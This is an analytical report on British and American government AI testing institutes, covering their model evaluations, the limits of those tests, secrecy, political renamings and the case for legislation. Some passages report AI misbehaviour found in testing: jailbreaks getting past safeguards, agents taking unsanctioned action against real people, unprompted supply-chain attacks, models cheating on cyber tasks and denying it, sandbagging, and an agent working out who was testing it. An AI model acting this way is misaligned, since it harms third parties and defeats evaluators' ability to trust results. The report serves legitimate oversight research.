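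The testers compared Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already available. This helped them judge what the new model added, because a model that can do no more than existing ones gives attackers little they did not already have.

Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for technical faults, corrected the prompts and tools, and then ran the full set. For the cyber tasks, they gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

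UK AISI used 47 cyber tasks, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts rated each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years' professional security experience. Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks, and its previous version solved 82%. On the apprentice tasks the scores were 36% and 29%, a difference of one task out of 14. Three tasks rated above apprentice level were not solved by any model tested, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

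The US institute tested Sonnet on biology with more than 1,100 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. Sonnet did worse than human experts at planning cloning experiments, correcting laboratory protocols and reading figures. It matched them at reading tables, and slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the testers had given it suitable software. The UK institute also tested Sonnet on biology but did not publish the results.

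Both institutes found that jailbreaks could routinely get past the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. In their disclaimer, they warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The institutes tested o1's cyber, biology and software skills but not its safeguards, because OpenAI had given them an early version without the full protections planned for the public one. This version also made errors when using tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher.

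This time the US institute had the kind of outside help that its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had planned. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

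The table gives the main results of both joint tests. "Best rival" is the highest score among the comparison models, which included the upgraded Sonnet in the o1 test.

| Test | Tester | Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
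| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as the models already available, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model could. The public challenges came from human competitions, so the testers knew how long the fastest team had taken on each one. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

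The tests behind these tables could detect a large jump in ability, but they could not reliably rank two similar models. Sonnet scored 36% on 14 apprentice tasks, then 46% on 13 such tasks a month later in the full o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). One more success and one fewer task would account for the change. The same report lists o1's apprentice score as 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results.

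### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models of 2024 are now far behind the frontier. In December 2025 the UK institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of testing on more than 30 models. It found rapid improvement in every field:

- The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 one model became the first to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.
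- Models completed software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.
- Every frontier model tested beat human experts at solving problems with laboratory experiments.
- On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, faster than before. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

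In July the two institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings a week after its release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making its weights public. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker had already entered.

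Tests of this kind carry their own risk. In August 2026, the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests until it had improved its security (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The institute also tests what a model does when nobody has told it to cause harm. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Testing only a model's skill would show that it could do this, but not that it might do so unprompted.

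#### How CAISI measures the gap with China

The US institute, now under the name CAISI, published several evaluations of Chinese models. In the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks from five fields and combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability of success is

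p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

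By this measure DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests, some of them private, before seeing the results. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but on CAISI's private programming test it fell 16 points behind. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's developers had prepared it for the well-known tests. Whatever the reason, buyers who relied on the company's figures would have missed the difference.

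The UK institute estimated that the same model was just four to seven months behind the best closed models, but it tested only cyber skills. Any such estimate depends on the skills tested and the models chosen for comparison.

The politics around these evaluations give some reason for caution. When NIST released CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later results do not always support this message. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged in cost as well as performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI (2026) also judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2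 of December 2025. These findings make it less likely that CAISI adjusts its results to please officials, though officials could still influence which evaluations it publishes.

### Why passing is not a certificate

Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorsed a model as safe and that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks. Conjecture had given the same warning in 2023.

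Scores can be too low when testers do not get a model to perform as well as it can. The Trends Report describes how the British testers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by almost ten percentage points. In 2026 they found that letting models use more computation also raised scores. In both joint tests of 2024, the institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and a criminal group or a hostile state could spend far more.

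Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If a model gets the right answer by a shortcut, its score may be a poor measure of the skill the task was meant to test.

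Models may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse in a test than they could. The UK institute found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By December 2025 it had found no model sandbagging unprompted during its tests. But in April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and some of its recent research. A model that knows who is testing it could behave well only for the test, so a good result is weaker evidence unless the testers can show that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

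#### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2024, after interviewing dozens of specialists, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations could help explore what models can do but were not enough to establish that AI products were safe in real conditions. Companies can choose the tests that suit them best, and existing tests were particularly poor at finding effects on minority communities. Testers who cannot see the training data also find it harder to anticipate a model's dangerous abilities.

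The Ada Lovelace Institute's most fundamental objection, which it had also raised in 2023, was that safety depends on how people use a system. Regulators can test a car engine or a medicine knowing roughly how people will use it, but a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the UK institute to work with the regulators of particular fields and test finished products, perhaps starting with the AI tools the government itself was trying out. It also argued that testing was "meaningless" without the power to block a release.

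The two institutes had admitted many of the same technical limits, so the dispute was mainly about what to do next. The word "meaningless" goes too far, because a developer can fix a weakness voluntarily and ministers can prepare for a danger even if they cannot stop the product that creates it. The UK institute has since done more work on how people use AI, including studies of political persuasion and emotional support, though its best-known tests still concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

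### What the institutes keep private

The British government founded the institute to provide what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called "publicly accountable evaluations". But during its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. When the Trends Report came out, the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* listed greater transparency and better public understanding among the reasons for publishing it.

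The institute had reasons for secrecy besides protecting companies' trade secrets. Ilott and Leung said results often contained sensitive material, and the Trends Report left out details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, for example, might help someone build one. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that the institute also keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers cannot game the tests.

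These reasons justify hiding the questions and the dangerous answers, but not everything the institute withholds. For example, the Trends Report describes how long an expert needed to get past two leading models' safeguards against biological misuse, but doesn't name the models. One took ten minutes, and the other, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Naming the weaker model immediately could have attracted attackers, but naming both after the weaker model's developer had fixed the fault would have let customers see which developer took more care. It would also have annoyed a company whose goodwill the institute relied on for access.

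Even the 2024 reports came too late for the public to use at launch. The institutes published the Sonnet results four weeks after release and the o1 results 13 days after. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), issued on launch day, mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results.

### What the tests changed

The tests have had their clearest effect on safeguards. By December 2025 the UK institute had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. Companies have confirmed fixing some of the weaknesses the institutes reported, including those the UK institute found in GPT-5 and those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, in their 2024 summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests, the institutes did not mention any change to either model.

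The rise from ten minutes to seven hours also suggests that safeguards against biological misuse improved. The UK institute attributed this to extra layers of protection and to companies finding and fixing jailbreaks more quickly. Its reports probably contributed, but the companies also have their own testers, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from government testing. However, basic attacks still worked on some recent models, and protection was often much weaker outside biology.

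There is less evidence about whether the tests delayed releases. The summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests mention no delay to either launch. Two of TIME's sources said the Gemini Ultra test found no significant new risks, so it gave Google little reason to wait. This does not settle whether findings from another test ever delayed a release, since a developer can postpone a launch for many reasons and does not have to say which one mattered.

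Outside researchers have tried to judge the effects of testing from what companies disclose. One example is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Researchers would learn more if the institutes published a short record of each test some months after the model's release. It could list how long the institute had access to the model, how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many were fixed before launch and any change to the release date. None of these facts would tell an attacker how to misuse a model.

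## Keeping the mandate when governments change

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and the US institute under two presidents with opposing views on AI regulation. Neither had a law to protect it. Both were still testing models in the second half of 2026, though their names and the subjects they covered had changed.

### Labour's promised law

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new government told the House of Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and that it would soon consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, which would do more to secure the institute's existence than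 to expand its powers.

The Tony Blair Institute published its advice on the bill in September 2024 (summarised in Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*). It advised ministers to resist calls to turn the testing institute into a regulator, and to make it an independent arm's-length body that concentrates on advancing the science. It also recommended giving existing regulators more money and expertise, arguing that a new regulator for all of AI would take too long to set up.

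Under this plan the institute would have gained independence from ministers but no power over companies. Its director could have published findings that embarrassed the government with less risk to the institute, but would still have had to ask developers for their models. Jack Clark of Anthropic and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta contributed to the work, and their companies had an interest in keeping the testers from becoming a regulator. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-author who had been the department's only frontier AI researcher, knew from experience how much the testers depended on companies' cooperation.

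The bill never arrived. eWeek reported that Labour Prime Minister Keir Starmer appeared to be moving towards a more business-friendly position because strict rules might discourage investors. In November 2026, a committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to the announcement, which the defence trade body ADS republished as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Kyle also set up a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and his department said the institute would not focus on bias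 or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute has kept most of its original research subjects. In 2023 the government listed four: misuse, effects on society, safeguards and loss of control. The institute now lists cyber misuse and safeguards, and has divided loss of control into alignment, control and autonomy. It still studies manipulation, under the heading "human influence", and has a programme on how society can cope with widespread AI. The list no longer includes biased outputs, which the 2023 plan counted among the effects on society.

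The change therefore removed one politically contested subject from the institute's work and added crime. The work remains broader than the weapons and hacking that the word "security" might suggest. One of the main questions is still whether a model will resist human control, although few people would have called that a security matter in 2023.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. It saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber weaknesses could endanger national security. The UK institute's published research areas cover testing whether models help attackers, but not helping the military to use them. However, a tester that works closely with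 the military may find it harder to criticise AI systems that the military has adopted.

### Burnham's taskforce and the missing bill

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and his government announced a new AI Taskforce within a week. Its job is to transform public services and increase growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce as a whole reports to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

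Burnham's ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, as Rishi Sunak's had in 2023. They gave the new unit much the same job as the first AI taskforce had before it turned to safety, and moved the institute into the same office as the unit. In November 2023 ministers had separated the testers from the team promoting AI in public services, but the two now work close together again. This gives the institute easier access to the Prime Minister, and also puts it nearer to people whose success depends on wider use of AI.

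Its former staff have influence there too. Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, runs the new one. Jade Leung advises it on security.

Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Two weeks later Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

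At Labour's conference Narayan was less open to a new law. He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating this. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Rules on training in Britain also do not help the institute with its main problem, which is obtaining the foreign models it most needs to test.

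In October the Cabinet Office said ministers might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. Ministers would also look at how serious incidents and near misses should be reported. Reporting duties would help the government learn more about accidents, but would not give the institute a right to examine a model before release.

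The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) went much further on 18 November, identifying ten gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify developers' safety claims independently and stop a deployment. The MPs praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

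Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which it could improve itself without human direction. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not announce a law requiring them to accept it.

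### Washington in 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order. This ended the requirement that developers report on their largest models but left the US institute in place.

The institute was probably in the most danger over the next few weeks. Its director left in February 2025, and that month the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, a category that included most of the institute's staff. The institute survived, but at the time people outside the administration could not be confident that it would.

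In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would help American companies innovate. Yet he kept its central work, which was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it two jobs that the Biden administration had not: comparing American AI with that of rivals, and opposing foreign rules that he considered burdensome to American companies.

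Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It gave CAISI several tasks:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and other agencies
- assess the security weaknesses and foreign influence that might come with using adversaries' AI systems
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions
- help keep the government's national security tests up to date.

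The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. As in Britain, the new government dropped subjects it associated with its political opponents and kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 order had mostly instructed NIST to help others test models, so the institute's written instructions to do its own testing were clearer under Trump than at its founding.

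### A voluntary framework and an export ban

By May 2026 the administration was considering a system for reviewing models with strong cyber abilities before release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no legal authority to make such reviews compulsory, but could use CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency to run voluntary ones.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that took a similar approach. It asked developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order also set up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to share and fix software vulnerabilities.

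Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the same section provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A compulsory system would need such a benchmark too. Just Security argued that the courts would block a compulsory system unless an existing law, or a new one from Congress, gave the president the power to create it.

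The administration soon used an existing power for a similar purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) reported that the controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, and restored them on 1 July. According to Coleman and Lawrence, the controls also cut off the UK institute, even though it was one of the few organisations that had examined Mythos before release.

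On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. The company acted under pressure from the administration, RANE (2026) reported, and said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

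#### Is this licensing?

In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system that left many questions open. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had already called it "a licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress also thought it was voluntary in name only. These organisations usually disagree about regulation, so their agreement makes this description somewhat more credible.

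A licensing system normally requires a company to get permission before it sells a product, lets an official refuse, and sets out the grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. The government showed in June that it could hold back a model or decide who used it first. A developer that had seen this happen to Anthropic would be unwise to ignore a "voluntary" request. But two cases do not establish that every new model needs permission, and because the framework is unpublished, companies do not know the grounds for refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This can be worse for a company than a formal licence, because the company cannot tell in advance what would satisfy the officials.

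#### What CAISI did

CAISI's powers did not change in June. It tested models under its agreements with developers, while the Commerce Department imposed the export controls under a separate power. There is no public evidence that a CAISI test led to the controls. According to the Cato Institute, the government justified them with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an expert-led evaluation behind the decision. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that it was safe.

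The threat of export controls gives developers a stronger reason to cooperate with CAISI, since they will want evidence to show the officials who might restrict them. But Anthropic cooperated and was not protected, which weakens that reason. If the government ignores its own testers when it makes its most important decision, a company may conclude that its time is better spent lobbying the White House.

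The table separates the changes of name from changes in what the institutes study and what the government can make companies do.

| Date | Name | Subjects | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, January 2025 | Unchanged | Biden's instructions revoked | The duty to report on the largest models ends |
| UK, February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Crime added, bias dropped | Unchanged |
| US, June and July 2025 | CAISI | Weapons and cyber tests kept, Chinese models and foreign competition added | Unchanged |
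| US, June 2026 | Unchanged | More attention to cyber abilities | Commerce Department uses export controls; CAISI gains no power |
| UK, July 2026 | Unchanged | No change announced | Unchanged |
| US, by October 2026 | CAISSI | No change announced | No new power announced |

Renaming the institutes brought no new power over companies. The largest increase in government power over releases came in June 2026, without a new law.

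### Why the institutes survived

#### Usefulness to national security

A new government may keep an institute because it helps protect the country. This explanation fits well with the subjects the two governments chose. Labour ministers in London and Republican officials in Washington both kept the tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and both moved away from bias. The UK institute dropped bias from its list even though it had brought in people to study social effects in 2023.

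Security work is a weaker explanation for the survival of the institutes themselves. Biden had told the American institute to work with the National Security Agency in October 2024, four months before its staff risked dismissal. Trump's officials could also have closed it and given its work to the security agencies or the Department of Energy, which already had much of the necessary classified knowledge. Britain's Labour government kept its institute for seven months before renaming it the AI Security Institute, though the government may have valued the security work from the start.

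#### Staff whom ministers needed

The institutes may also have lasted because ministers had nobody else who could do the work. The British evidence for this is strong. Before the Taskforce began hiring, the technology department had almost no expertise in frontier AI. Westminster Brief reports that when an MP asked in May 2026 what contact the government had with companies such as Anthropic, the minister began by praising the institute. Two months later Burnham broke up the department but kept the institute and moved it closer to him.

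His November warning also relied on the institute's work. The directors had written to him that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he quoted their conclusion to MPs. A prime minister could get a similar warning from a company or a university, but could less easily present it as the government's own assessment.

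Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, add that the institute is useful in diplomacy. It was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models, and they think such access helps both national security and growth. Coleman and Lawrence call the institute's expertise Britain's main source of leverage with Washington. That leverage was limited, since the Americans still cut off the institute under the June controls.

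This explanation fits the US administration's behaviour less well. The administration removed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at two leading companies, within days of choosing him to lead CAISI, and apparently imposed the export controls without a formal evaluation. In October it planned to move some CAISI officials to the White House, which suggests it had come to value the staff, but moving them could also leave the institute with little to do.

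#### The advantage of being weak

Both institutes may also have survived because they threatened nobody. CAISI cost $10 million a year and could not block a product, so opponents of licensing could defend it as the better alternative. A commentary in the Washington Examiner praised its voluntary tests as an early alert system, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that the tests made coercive powers unnecessary.

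British ministers have used their institute in a similar way. In an April written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that most AI should be regulated where people use it and that the institute's job was to build evidence for government decisions. Such an institute lets ministers show that they take the danger seriously without passing a law.

If the institutes survived partly because they were weak, giving them powers could create enemies with a reason to close them. Two cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributed. The evidence favours staff as the explanation in Britain, and a mixture of security work and low cost in the United States. If a government closed its institute while it was still doing useful security work, that would be strong evidence against the security explanation.

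### Should the law protect an institute?

A "statutory footing" could mean a law that requires the institute to exist, makes it independent of ministers, gives it a right to examine models, or lets it stop a release. Labour's 2024 promise was mainly about the institute's existence, and the Blair Institute wanted independence as well. The business committee listed access to models and the power to halt a deployment as separate gaps, so Parliament could address one without the other.

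The case for guaranteeing an institute's existence by law comes from Washington in early 2025, when the commerce secretary could have closed the American institute on his own authority. The uncertainty probably made it harder to recruit people with better-paid offers elsewhere. A law would also let the legislature decide what the institute is for. Neither Parliament nor Congress voted when ministers dropped bias from the British programme and Lutnick gave the American centre the job of opposing foreign regulation.

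The bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would do this for CAISI. Roll Call reported that it would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

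That limit illustrates the case against a statute. A number that looks reasonable one year can become a serious obstacle the next, and Congress would have to pass another law to change it. A British law written in early 2023 might have committed the original Taskforce to buying AI for hospitals instead of testing models.

A statute also protects an institute less than it seems to. Congress decides spending each year, so it could authorise $20 million and provide nothing. A hostile minister could leave the director's post empty or ignore the institute's findings. A law confirming CAISI's existence also would not have prevented the export controls, because they came from another part of the department.

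The case for a right of access is stronger, because voluntary cooperation has already failed to give the UK institute access to some of the models it wanted to test. But a British law would mainly apply to products on the British market, and it could not override American export controls. The business committee acknowledged that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The James Madison Institute raised another objection to letting governments approve or refuse releases, warning that a government might begin by asking for protection against cyber weapons and later demand that a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Lutnick's and Trump's interest in the political content of AI makes this a real risk. But in June 2026 the American government restricted a model without a licensing statute, published criteria or a reported expert evaluation, which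 weakens the case for leaving the law as it is. A law could leave officials less room for political demands than they have now if it limited the grounds for restricting a release to specific dangers, required a written technical finding and gave the company a right of appeal.

These considerations favour a short statute over a detailed one. It could guarantee the institute's existence, protect its director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, and require developers selling in the country to give it access to new frontier models for a fixed period before release. The act could leave the choice of tests, staff numbers and subjects to the institute, which can change them as the models change. Ministers would still control the budget and could weaken an institute they no longer wanted.

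## Judging how much the proposals caused

Researchers began asking for state testing of AI in 2021, and two governments were doing it by 2024. This makes influence plausible, but ministers could have reached the same idea another way. A claim that a proposal produced a policy should pass four tests:

1. Date: the proposal came before the decision.
2. Match: the policy shares specific features with the proposal, preferably ones that other designers would have been unlikely to choose.
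3. Carrier: a known person or document took the idea to the people who decided.
4. Rivals: no other explanation fits the decision better.

The date test can rule a proposal out, but it cannot show that the proposal mattered. It can also miss earlier influence, because authors often talk to officials before they publish. Mulani and Whittlestone, for example, interviewed officials while writing their plan. Such a conversation may have had an effect even where the published paper came too late, but anyone who claims so needs evidence of the conversation.

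How much a proposal could have mattered also depends on the decision. The British government announced the Taskforce in March 2023, secured the promise of access in May, settled on a safety brief by September and created the permanent institute in November. A paper published in July could have affected the safety brief but came too late to produce the promise of access.

The table applies the tests to the British proposals. The second column gives the earliest decision each proposal could have influenced, given its date.

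| Proposal | Earliest decision | Match | Known carrier | Stronger rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Taskforce | Weak: monitoring and experts, but placed in other bodies | Jade Leung, from October 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Taskforce | Partial: in-house skill, but no privileged access | Both authors, but only after the Taskforce existed | ChatGPT and the companies' warnings |
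| AI Council, December 2022 | Taskforce | Good: a national plan for large language models | Its letter to the science minister | ChatGPT, which also prompted the letter |
| Blair and Hague, February 2023 | Taskforce | Good: "sovereign" AI for public services | Possibly Matt Clifford | ChatGPT and the AI Council's letter |
| Blair and Hague, June 2023 | Safety brief | Weak: a state laboratory, without its unusual features | None known | Scientists' warnings and the coming summit |
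| Mulani and Whittlestone, June 2023 | Safety brief | Weak: Britain did not adopt the reports on training | The officials they interviewed | The access promise, already made |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, July 2023 | Safety brief | Weak: voluntary sharing, but no licences | Jess Whittlestone | The access promise, already made |
| Clark, July 2023 | Safety brief | Good: testing first, by a technical team, mostly through an API | None known | Ian Hogarth's own views, and the companies' refusal to share weights |
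| Conjecture, July 2023 | Safety brief | Weak: no safety certificates, but none of its legal powers | None known | Testers' own knowledge of their limits |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2023 | Safety brief | Weak: a way to report harm | None known | The government's existing plans to monitor risk |

None of the ten proposals passes every test. The AI Council's comes closest, though only for the Taskforce's original brief. The council was an official panel that wrote directly to a minister three months before the announcement and asked for roughly what ministers then set up.

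### The Blair Institute's two reports

The report that proposed Sentinel came out on 13 June 2023, three months after the government announced the Taskforce and a day after Rishi Sunak announced the companies' promise of access, so it cannot have been the source of either. Blair and Hague acknowledged that the Taskforce came first, writing that the government was "right to have created" it.

The report's proposals may have strengthened the unit. The report recommended that the unit's leader answer directly to the Prime Minister, but the government had already said in March that the unit would report to him and to the science secretary. It also called for legislation to give the unit the freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce, but none followed. The government named Hogarth as chair five days after the report, too soon for the report to have prompted the search. More likely, the report made it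 easier for Sunak to call the institute permanent that November, because a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader had jointly backed a state laboratory for AI safety.

Sentinel itself is a poor match for the institute. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, an extract from the report posted on a discussion forum for effective altruists, gives the full design. Like Sentinel, the institute is a public body that examines advanced models, keeps some of its tests secret and works with other countries, but almost any government that wanted to test models would have arrived at these features. The institute did not get Sentinel's distinctive features, which were a leader from a frontier laboratory, access to the companies' code, the legal freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and a path to becoming an international regulator.

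Blair and Hague had also published an earlier report, on 22 February 2023, before the government announced the Taskforce. *How Refreshing?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, dates the strategy that announced the Taskforce to 13 March, 19 days after the report. The report called for government-led development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" to support public services. In April the UK government said that the Taskforce would build "sovereign" capabilities so that public services could benefit.

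The two documents also share a statistic. Blair and Hague cited MIT research suggesting that wide use of AI tools in research and development could triple productivity growth. Ministers cited unnamed research for the same tripling and attributed it to the adoption of foundation models in general. The shared statistic is better evidence of borrowing than a shared aim, but officials could have found the MIT research themselves or heard of it from an adviser.

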